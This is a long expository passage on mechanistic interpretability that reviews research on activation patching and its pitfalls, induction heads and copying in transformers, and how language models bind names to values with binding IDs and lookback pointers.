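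Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). When they tested for an algorithm with one variable for each pair's equality, the method reached 100% accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60% and chance was about 50%. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the directions. They then searched within the representation of "*w* = *x*" for a part that encoded which object *w* was, and got 51%. So the network seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities, as expected if it has a variable for equality.

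In a second experiment they used BERT, a transformer language model from Google, and a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The accuracy was again 100%, but this time the supposed code for the relation could be split into separate codes for the two words, with accuracies of 97–98%. The network had stored the two words at that point, and a later part could work out the relation from them. Interchange accuracy can therefore be perfect even when the network has not yet computed the variable.

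The search also has a lot of freedom, even when it is limited to rotations. On random networks that performed at chance, it failed when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Barez and colleagues cite a result that sufficiently complicated maps can fit an algorithm even to a random network.

### Waking a dormant path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that patching a learned direction can create a mechanism instead of finding one. Its smallest example turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃, which equals *x*. The first number is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third alone produces the output.

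If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction midway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input. The patch has used the difference in the disconnected number, *h*₁, to change the dormant one, *h*₂, while leaving *h*₃, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and its circuit for this uses information about which name came first. They patched this information and measured the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference is gone:

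| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Causally connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching along one learned direction cut its preference nearly in half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same removal, and earlier work on the circuit had already suggested that the information passes through there.

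Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about distributed representations. They calculate that even the good direction in the small example, *h*₃, fails the test, because removing its disconnected part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the rest of the direction to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the good and bad directions, so little can be concluded from the example.

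A better objection is that the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that several components share the task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. That is a fair point, but patching the whole MLP had no useful effect, so it is hard to believe that the learned direction shows the MLP's normal contribution.

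Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part's effect exceeds the whole exactly when the rest has an opposing effect. In the small example, patching along the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ raises the output by 4, patching along their difference lowers it by 4, and patching *h*₃ raises it by 4, for a total of 4. A search that favors larger effects will tend to pick the part that raises the output and leave out the part that lowers it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared across fourteen models. Patching the whole state at the same place is an easy check that requires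 no learning.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a method that works properly can leave more than one explanation possible. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, raise the problem that different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Wu and colleagues give the small example of *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two ways that can't be told apart from the output. The equality network has a version of this problem. In its larger form, an algorithm with variables for both equalities scored 99%, and so did one with a variable for only the left equality. These two are compatible because one is a coarser description of the other, but in general a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out the alternatives. Researchers have to test those too, preferably on inputs where the algorithms predict different outputs.

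### Combining the evidence

Agreement between methods is most useful when the methods fail in different ways. A probe and a similarity analysis can both pick up information that the network never uses, so combining them helps less than adding a patching experiment to either one. For the three-line program, a strong case would include a code for x that looks the same when x is 7 and when x is 3, a swap that makes the network print 3, and an ablation that impairs the network much more than matched controls do. The swap result should also hold up when compared with patching the whole state.

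The explanation should then predict something new. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring whether people given an explanation predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs better than people without one. Here, a researcher could insert an unrelated assignment, such as z = 5, between the first two lines. If the network finds the value through the name x, it should still print 7, and swapping only the binding of z should not change the output. If it instead counts back a fixed number of tokens, it should start making mistakes.

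## Induction heads and copying

Suppose a text contains the nonsense words "zup mel" and, a page later, "zup" again. If each word is a single token, a trained language model will usually predict "mel" next, even if the two words never occurred together in its training data. Much of this ability comes from pairs of attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs in small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. They called the second head of each pair an induction head because predicting that "mel" will follow "zup" again resembles inductive reasoning.

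### How two heads copy a token

The first head in the pair, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it and copies information about that token into a spare part of the residual stream. The position of "mel" then holds both the token "mel" and the information that "zup" came before it.

The induction head, in a later layer, makes its keys from these notes and its query from the current token. At the second "zup", the query matches the key at "mel", so the head attends there. The value vector at that position carries "mel", and the head's output raises the logit for "mel". If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, and adds almost nothing.

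Elhage and colleagues call the matching step key composition, because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Let *a* be the embedding of the current token and *b* the embedding of the token just before some earlier position. Leaving out smaller terms, the induction head's score for that position is

score = *a*ᵀ*Mb*

Here *M* is the product of three matrices: the induction head's query and key matrices, and the matrix that produces the previous-token head's output. If *M* were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of *a* and *b*, which is high when both tokens are "zup" and low when they differ. The token at the earlier position, "mel", has almost no influence on the score.

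It matters only in the copying step. If *c* is the embedding of "mel", the head adds *Nc* to the logits, where *N* combines the head's value and output matrices with the model's final matrix. The head copies if *Nc* raises the logit of "mel" more than it raises the others. To check both steps, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the trained matrices. Positive eigenvalues suggest, but don't prove, that a matrix matches each token with itself or copies it. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both steps.

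Induction heads can be built in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also uses positions. An earlier head at the second "zup" attends to the first "zup" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. Two models can therefore show the same copying behavior when one changes the keys and the other changes the queries.

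### Scoring a head on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. The sequence is random because in ordinary text, a head could attend to "Potter" after "Harry" simply from having learned that the words go together.

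Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a simple formula for the matching half. They draw 50 random tokens, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, and repeat them as *r*′₁ to *r*′₅₀. The score adds up the attention that the head pays to the right place:

*S* = Σᵢ *a*(*r*′ᵢ → *r*ᵢ₊₁)

where *a*(*r*′ᵢ → *r*ᵢ₊₁) is the weight on the token after the first copy when the head is at the second copy. They divide by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 sequences. A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the right tokens at three positions would score 0.8 on those positions.

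The test rules out the explanation that a head relies on a table of familiar pairs. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, so a random sequence almost certainly consists of unfamiliar ones. However, the score does not measure copying, so a head can score highly by attending to "mel" without making "mel" more likely as the next token.

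### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training to see when induction heads form. They also measured in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their measure was the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

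Prefix-matching scores and the gap in loss between early and late tokens both rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the model gave the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Olsson and colleagues call this shift the phase change. It appears as a bump in the training curve of every model except those with one layer, which cannot form ordinary induction heads and never learned much from context.

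Some predictions got worse after the phase change, as one would expect from a mechanism that predicts repetition. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the change, the models were better at repeating "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter".

Two things that happen together need not be connected, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the design. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key one position earlier:

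*k*ⱼ becomes *s k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

with *s* a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A head with this change can match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models then did learn from context, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier than before.

Ablations gave the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The results for small models with MLPs were less clear, and Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They still proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size, but described the evidence for large models as correlational.

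A replication published with the paper tested how closely the heads follow the simple rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches recovered about 65%. Matching two tokens in a row, so that "zup mel dov … zup mel" leads to "dov", recovered another 10%. The rule clearly accounts for most of the induction head's contribution, but about a quarter comes from something else.

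### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Some of the remainder in larger models may involve meaning. It helps to distinguish token induction, which reproduces the exact token, from concept induction, where the match, the output or both depend on what a word means. Olsson and colleagues give examples from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. These heads all score highly for matching on random tokens, but they do different things with real text:

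| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches categories | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Given the same passage in English, French and German, the translating head attends to the word in an earlier version that should come next, and its attention moves back and forth where the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation, and the head's low copying score is at least consistent with that. If a French word and its English equivalent have similar vectors when they reach the head, the same match-and-copy operation produces translation instead of repetition.

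"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the category-matching head on lines that each contain a pair of words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and an animal, followed by a number marking the type of pair. At "January bird", the head attended mostly to "April fish" and much less to "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of such problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to lines of the right type. That is impressive for a head defined only by literal copying, but a head following a rule over categories would not put the other 35% on the wrong lines. The examples were also selected, so they don't show how common such heads are.

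### Which heads carry few-shot learning

In-context learning usually means that a user gives a model a few worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model completes a new one. This is more specific than a falling loss. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads or function vector heads are responsible for it in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads output a compact code for the task that the examples illustrate.

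Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples each, removing selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier researchers had found. But induction heads and function vector heads are related. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both measures (none in seven of the models), yet a typical function vector head has a higher induction score than about 90–95% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations for each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop.

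The loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used gave the opposite ranking in all but the smaller models, although the difference was smaller in larger models. So the 2022 results can hold for loss and still be a poor guide to few-shot learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offers similar evidence. In the open model GPT-J, some of the heads that mattered most attended to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

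Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, a family with public snapshots from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many of the later function vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them as training went on, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning simple copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

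### Why copy heads form so abruptly

Most research on this uses tiny models and artificial data. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study only the previous-token head. Their model has a single attention layer and must output, at each position, the token before it. They describe its attention scores as a mixture of two patterns:

*G* = *c*₁*J*/*L* + *c*₂*D*/√*L*

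*J* is a matrix of ones, which spreads attention evenly over the whole text. *D* has ones only in the entries that pair a position with the token just before it, and *L* is the length of the text. Lavie and colleagues calculate which mixture is most probable after a given amount of training data. With ordinary softmax attention, there are two good solutions, one close to even attention and one close to exact copying. As the amount of training data increases, the best solution jumps from the first to the second at about 300 sequences. Networks trained in the usual way showed the same jump. Without the softmax, the change was gradual.

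This plausibly explains why the phase change is sudden, since an induction head can't work until something supplies the information it needs. But the theory is about the amount of data, not how long the model trains on it, and it covers only half of the circuit.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examine the whole circuit in a two-layer transformer with MLPs. Each training sequence moves among ten states, following one of *K* tables that give the probability of each next state. The network can predict well by memorising the tables and working out which one is in use, or by using an induction head to count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. It memorises the tables when *K* is small, but when *K* is large it suddenly develops the induction circuit and keeps it. For values in between, the induction circuit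 forms and works on new tables for a while, then gives way to memorisation.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits and suggest that the upper one marks the point where the tables no longer fit in the network. They also traced the circuit by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average, and found that the induction head's query, key and value vectors came mainly through the first MLP. An induction head doesn't need an MLP, so the two-head account describes the minimum circuit, and a network that has other parts may well use them.

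Builders can also supply the mechanism themselves. About 60% of the tokens in one popular training collection already occur in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, therefore add an output head that points to a place in the text and returns the token it finds there. The final probability of a token *v* is

*p*(*v*) = (1 − λ) *p*ₗₘ(*v*) + λ Σ α(*t*)

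where *p*ₗₘ is the model's ordinary prediction, λ is the probability of copying, and the sum covers the weights α(*t*) on all positions *t* that contain *v*. Models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 to 2 times faster, and they relied on fewer induction heads. Apparently the new part had taken over some of their work. Godey and Artzi also found that ordinary transformers fail a trivial copying task when the vocabulary is large. They blame the last matrix, which squeezes the training signal for all those tokens through a much shorter vector. The pointer largely avoids this because it returns whatever token is at the position, and nothing about that token has to be learned.

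### Is this an operation over a variable?

Copying is the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is about the simplest operation on a variable. A head that can copy any token would seem to pass Marcus's test of free generalisation in this simplest case. The results on random sequences only partly support this, because training had shaped the embedding of every token in them. The pairs were new, but the copying matrix could in principle contain 65,536 separately learned mappings, one from each token to itself. This objection is substantial because Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that large transformers fail to copy a symbol with an untrained embedding.

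In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) use a fresh random vector for each "token", so the model has no vocabulary to memorise. The last vector correlates with a single earlier vector at an unknown position, and the model must output a transformed version of the vector after that one. Transformers solved the task with a previous-token head and an induction head, both of which appeared along with a sharp drop in loss. When Gonon and colleagues then trained only these models' input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a standard collection of handwritten characters, the models learned the new task quickly.

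This is good evidence that the circuit can be content-independent. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a new symbol in a direction that training has barely touched, because many random vectors together cover every direction in the space. But a language model may not learn the general version. Gonon and colleagues note that when the tokens to be matched come from a fixed list, a network may learn a circuit that works only for those tokens.

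Of the four points on the checklist, the induction head does best on indirection, since it uses "zup" as an address and returns what is stored there. It also has a kind of binding, because the note at "mel" links the words for as long as the text stays in the context. But a program can overwrite a binding, so that after x = 7 and then x = 3, the value of x is 3. After "zup mel" and then "zup dov", a simple induction head's query matches both places, and it outputs a mixture of "mel" and "dov". This mixture suits the sequences of Gibson and colleagues, where the aim is to estimate how often each state follows, but it is the wrong result for assigning values.

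At least in small models, behaviour also depends on the circuit. To meet the checklist's slightly stronger requirement, changing a binding should change the answer to match. Ablating a head or replacing its attention pattern comes close to testing this but does not test it directly.

The induction circuit does not represent the variable. The note "preceded by zup" stays the same whatever token follows "zup", as the name x stays the same whatever its value. But the note describes only a token and its neighbour, and the circuit has no representation of a role such as "the first item". In the ABA pattern from the infant experiments, the answer after "wo fe" is "wo". An induction head that matches literal tokens has nothing to attend to if "fe" has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues found other heads, which they call symbolic induction heads, that solve such patterns by predicting the abstract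 variable instead of the next token.

A single induction head also can't chain operations. At the end of the three-line program, the only earlier y is followed by an equals sign, so the induction head raises the logit for "=". To predict 7, the model has to skip the equals sign, find that y took its value from x, and then look up x. That requires more heads in later layers and a link between 7 and the name x that doesn't depend on the two being adjacent.

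## Binding a value to a name

Given the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", a language model will answer "Rome". The answer can't come from its weights, because this Bob wasn't in its training data and the weights don't change while it processes the prompt. A simple induction head doesn't help much either, because the token after the earlier "Bob" is "lives". So the model has to link Bob to Rome in the vectors it computes from the prompt, and keep this link separate from the one between Alice and Paris.

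### A shared tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models bind a value to a name by giving both the same tag, called a binding ID. If a text pairs Alice with Paris and Bob with Rome, the model gives "Alice" and "Paris" one binding ID and "Bob" and "Rome" another. The ID marks a pair as the first, the second and so on, regardless of what the pair contains. To answer a question about Bob's city, the model looks for the city that has the same binding ID as Bob.

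If the model attaches IDs by simple addition, the vectors at the two tokens of pair *k* are

*h*(name) = *f*(name) + *b*ₑ(*k*)

*h*(city) = *g*(city) + *b*ₐ(*k*)

Here *f* and *g* give the vectors for the content, while *b*ₑ(*k*) and *b*ₐ(*k*) stand for the same ID on the name and on the city. Addition doesn't lose the structure here, because the name and the city stay at separate positions and the model only has to recover the tag from each sum. (Paul Smolensky's tensor products, an older proposal, multiply the two vectors instead.)

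Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta, with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To answer that Bob is in Bangkok, the model also has to recall Thailand's capital.

They first checked whether a country's vectors contain anything about the person who lives there. They replaced the vectors for France with those for a country at the same position in another prompt. If the new vectors had included the name of the person who lived there in the other prompt, the model should have become confused. Instead, it answered as if Alice lived in the new country, and its answers about Bob stayed the same.

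They also changed where the tokens appeared to be, which is possible because these models add position information during attention and don't store it in the embeddings. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, had little effect. Giving a country a later apparent position made it somewhat more likely for both names, so they corrected their accuracy scores for this bias.

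The most direct test exchanged the IDs themselves. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the two IDs:

Δ = *b*ₐ(2) − *b*ₐ(1)

Adding Δ to the vector for the first country and subtracting it from the vector for the second should exchange their tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the names. These are the shares of answers that were right for the original prompt:

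| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs exchanged | Names' IDs exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second name | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model choosing at random between the two cities would have scored about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that it consistently gave the other person's city. The last column is even stronger evidence, because two exchanges of tags should cancel out, and they did, whereas damage to the vectors would have added up. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

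The IDs also carry over between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added IDs estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy rose to 0.80 with IDs from sentences about people's favourite foods and to 0.71 with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs and 0.31 for random vectors. So the code for "second pair" is largely the same whatever the pair is about. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that small models also develop them if the training data is diverse enough.

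There is at least one exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice question that listed its options first, as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced the vectors at the ends of those two lines with vectors from the same positions in a prompt with the labels swapped. The text at those positions was the same in both prompts, yet the replacement almost completely reversed the model's choice of labels. Those vectors must have contained the label and the option together, so the model didn't need a shared tag to link them.

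### Pointers to stored content

A tag is useful only if a later layer can follow it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces how this happens in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

In a mechanism called a lookback, the model places one copy of a tag next to information it may need later and another where it will need that information. The first copy serves as an address and produces a key. The second serves as a pointer and produces a query. When the query matches the key, attention brings over the information, called the payload. An induction head also matches a query with a key, but its query comes from the current token itself, whereas a lookback's query and key come from copies of a separate tag.

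The tags in these stories encode whether a character, container or drink came first or second. Prakash and colleagues call them ordering IDs, a term from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui's *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. The model answers using two lookbacks. It first uses the tags of the character and the container to find the tag of the right drink, then uses that tag to fetch the drink.

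One experiment shows the two stages clearly. Suppose a story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In another story the characters appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final position from the tea story into the coffee story:

- When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer".
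- When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea".

Beer isn't the right answer to either story. The model could only have given this answer if the copied vector meant "the first drink" and did not yet contain any particular drink, which is clear evidence of indirection.

A third lookback occurs when the story also includes the fact that one character can see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer only up to about layer 23, and patching the question changed it only after about layer 31. Between those layers, Prakash and colleagues had to patch both to change the answer. This would be expected if the sentence held an address and the question held a pointer, since changing only one would leave them mismatched. The payload's contents are less clear.

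Each of these experiments used only 80 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly before patching. The cases had only two characters, so the experiments also can't show whether the model would distinguish an eleventh item from a twelfth.

### Position, name and direct pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found that looking up a pair by its place in the list is only one of three mechanisms. Models also match the name in the question, which the paper calls lexical retrieval, or follow a direct pointer to the answer token, which it calls reflexive retrieval.

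Direct pointers are useful because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. After "Tim loves tea", a model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the place where it stored "Tim" next to "tea". "Who loves tea?" is harder because the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", and the model can retrieve this pointer when it reads "tea" in the question.

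In ordinary prompts all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, which list what each person loves:

| Prompt | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Ann prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

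They took the vector at the final position of the Ann prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the Tim prompt. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

| Content of the copied vector | Answer in the Tim prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The name Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

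The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the vector might already contain the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used second prompts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the first prompt. Copying the vector from the second prompt into the first before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

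Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main test on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, such as "John performed rock music on the piano", position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if position gave the model only an approximate location. As the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, position became less reliable in the middle, and names and direct pointers partly compensated. Names mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and direct pointers when it asked for the first.

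These results need not conflict with the finding that exchanging the tokens' apparent positions had little effect, because they involve a different kind of position. Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's apparent place in the text, while the mechanism in *Mixing Mechanisms* relies on a group's number in the list, which is already stored in the model's vectors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. Suppose that position picks out group *p*, the name picks out group *l*, and the direct pointer picks out group *r*. The score for the item in group *i* is

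*Y*ᵢ = *u* *N*(*i*; *p*, σₚ²) + *v*ₗ [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ [*i* = *r*]

*N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σₚ that depends on where *p* falls in the list. Each square bracket is one if the equation inside it is true and zero otherwise. Names and direct pointers therefore favour exactly one group, while position also favours nearby groups. The weights *u*, *v*ₗ and *w*ᵣ come from fitting the formula to Gemma's responses.

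They compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A version in which position alone picks out exactly one group, as earlier research had suggested, scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). A version with all three mechanisms but a single spike instead of the bell curve scored 0.85, so the blur around the right position is part of the mechanism. The scores compare probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

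### How images change the mix

Training affects which mechanism a model relies on. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on puzzles that describe coloured shapes, assign an item to each shape, and ask which item goes with a colour. If the circle is red and item A belongs to the circle, then the answer for "red" is item A. The training puzzles had up to eight shapes, and the model learned to solve them perfectly. On puzzles with more shapes, it was right only 37.2% of the time.

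Buzeta and colleagues then continued training on images of the shapes instead of descriptions, and finally on a mixture of image and text puzzles. The training puzzles still never had more than eight shapes, but the model's accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%, averaged over 12 runs with three image encoders (the networks that turn a picture into vectors).

Images take up many more positions than short descriptions, so the model might have benefited simply from training on a wider range of positions. To check this, Buzeta and colleagues put filler tokens, which the model could not attend to, between the pairs in the text. These are the accuracies on longer texts:

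| Training | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% | 83.6% |

Filler alone raised accuracy by 20 points, so the range of positions matters. But images added another 26 points among models trained with filler, so images must have had some other effect too.

Buzeta and colleagues used the patching test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to identify the mechanism. In the last layer, the model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position, and filler changed this only slightly. The models trained on images mostly matched content, such as the colour in the question, and continued to do so when they went back to text. The proposed explanation is that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so learning its position in a sequence doesn't help the model find it. Reliance on position also explains the failure on longer texts, since the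 model never had to learn a ninth position. Across runs, some models carried the colour through to the answer, while others used it to find the shape and carried the shape instead.

The evidence from large models is weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the text model it is based on. Name matching had 2.46 times as much effect as position in the Qwen 3 vision model and 1.82 times as much in its text counterpart. In Qwen 2 and 2.5, the ratios for the vision and text models differed by only about 0.1. The vision models may also differ from the text models in other parts of their training, so images may not be the cause.

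Buzeta and colleagues call name matching "symbolic" binding, a much narrower use of the word than in debates about symbol systems. Retrieval by position is in one respect more abstract, because "the second pair" works the same way whatever the pair contains, while matching "Ann" depends on the token "Ann". Ordinary programs use both methods, finding some data by name and other data by its place in a list. The result is good evidence that images make retrieval more robust, but it doesn't show that they make a network more like a symbol system.

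### Where retrieval breaks down

The confusion in the middle of long lists fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that LLaMA 13B needs some distance between binding IDs to tell them apart. When they moved one pair's ID gradually towards the other's, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. IDs that were far apart worked, even if they were new combinations that the model had not produced itself. So the IDs lie in a continuous space. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, in a list of 20 groups, the vectors for the middle groups overlapped considerably.

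When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, name matching became weaker and information about position became vaguer. Hardly any position information was left for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

The number of pairs that a model can handle varies a lot. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures roughly how many pairs a prompt can contain before recall falls halfway to chance. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed between 3 and 6 pairs, while Qwen2.5 3B reached 24, the test's maximum. On the simpler of Buzeta and colleagues' retrieval tasks, the Qwen 3 vision models were still about 98% accurate with 400 statements. Evidently,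 the difficulty with middle items can be reduced by training and is not a fixed limit of the design.

A different problem arises when one token has to take part in two bindings. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link "food" both to what Alice prepares and to what Bob consumes. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models often got it wrong too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

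Missing information doesn't seem to be the cause. In lists of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey could read the previous character's trait from the vectors at the current character, where it has its own code. Qwen3-32B used this code to work out who came after Alice, but not to answer who was tall. For that, it used the tall character's own tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got the double sentences right, so newer models have some way around the problem, but nobody has yet traced how it works.

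### Is an ordinal index a variable?

A binding ID largely meets the criteria for a variable. It stays much the same whichever name and value are paired, it links the name to the value, a later layer uses it to fetch that value, and swapping IDs swaps the answers. Unlike the induction circuit, it also represents a role, such as "the second pair".

Models can also combine indices. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the vector at each city contained one index for the person and another for the relation, both numbered by order of mention. The cities formed a rough grid along two directions. When Dai and colleagues shifted only the relation index, the model's answer moved towards the same person's city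 for the next relation.

An index that only records the order of mention can still work like a variable's address in memory. The index does differ from a variable name, since a programmer can call a variable x wherever it occurs, while the second pair is second only because another pair came before it. But compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run, also replace names with numbered places in memory, and we still say the original program had variables. In this comparison, "Bob" is the variable, "Rome" is its value, and the index is the address that connects them.

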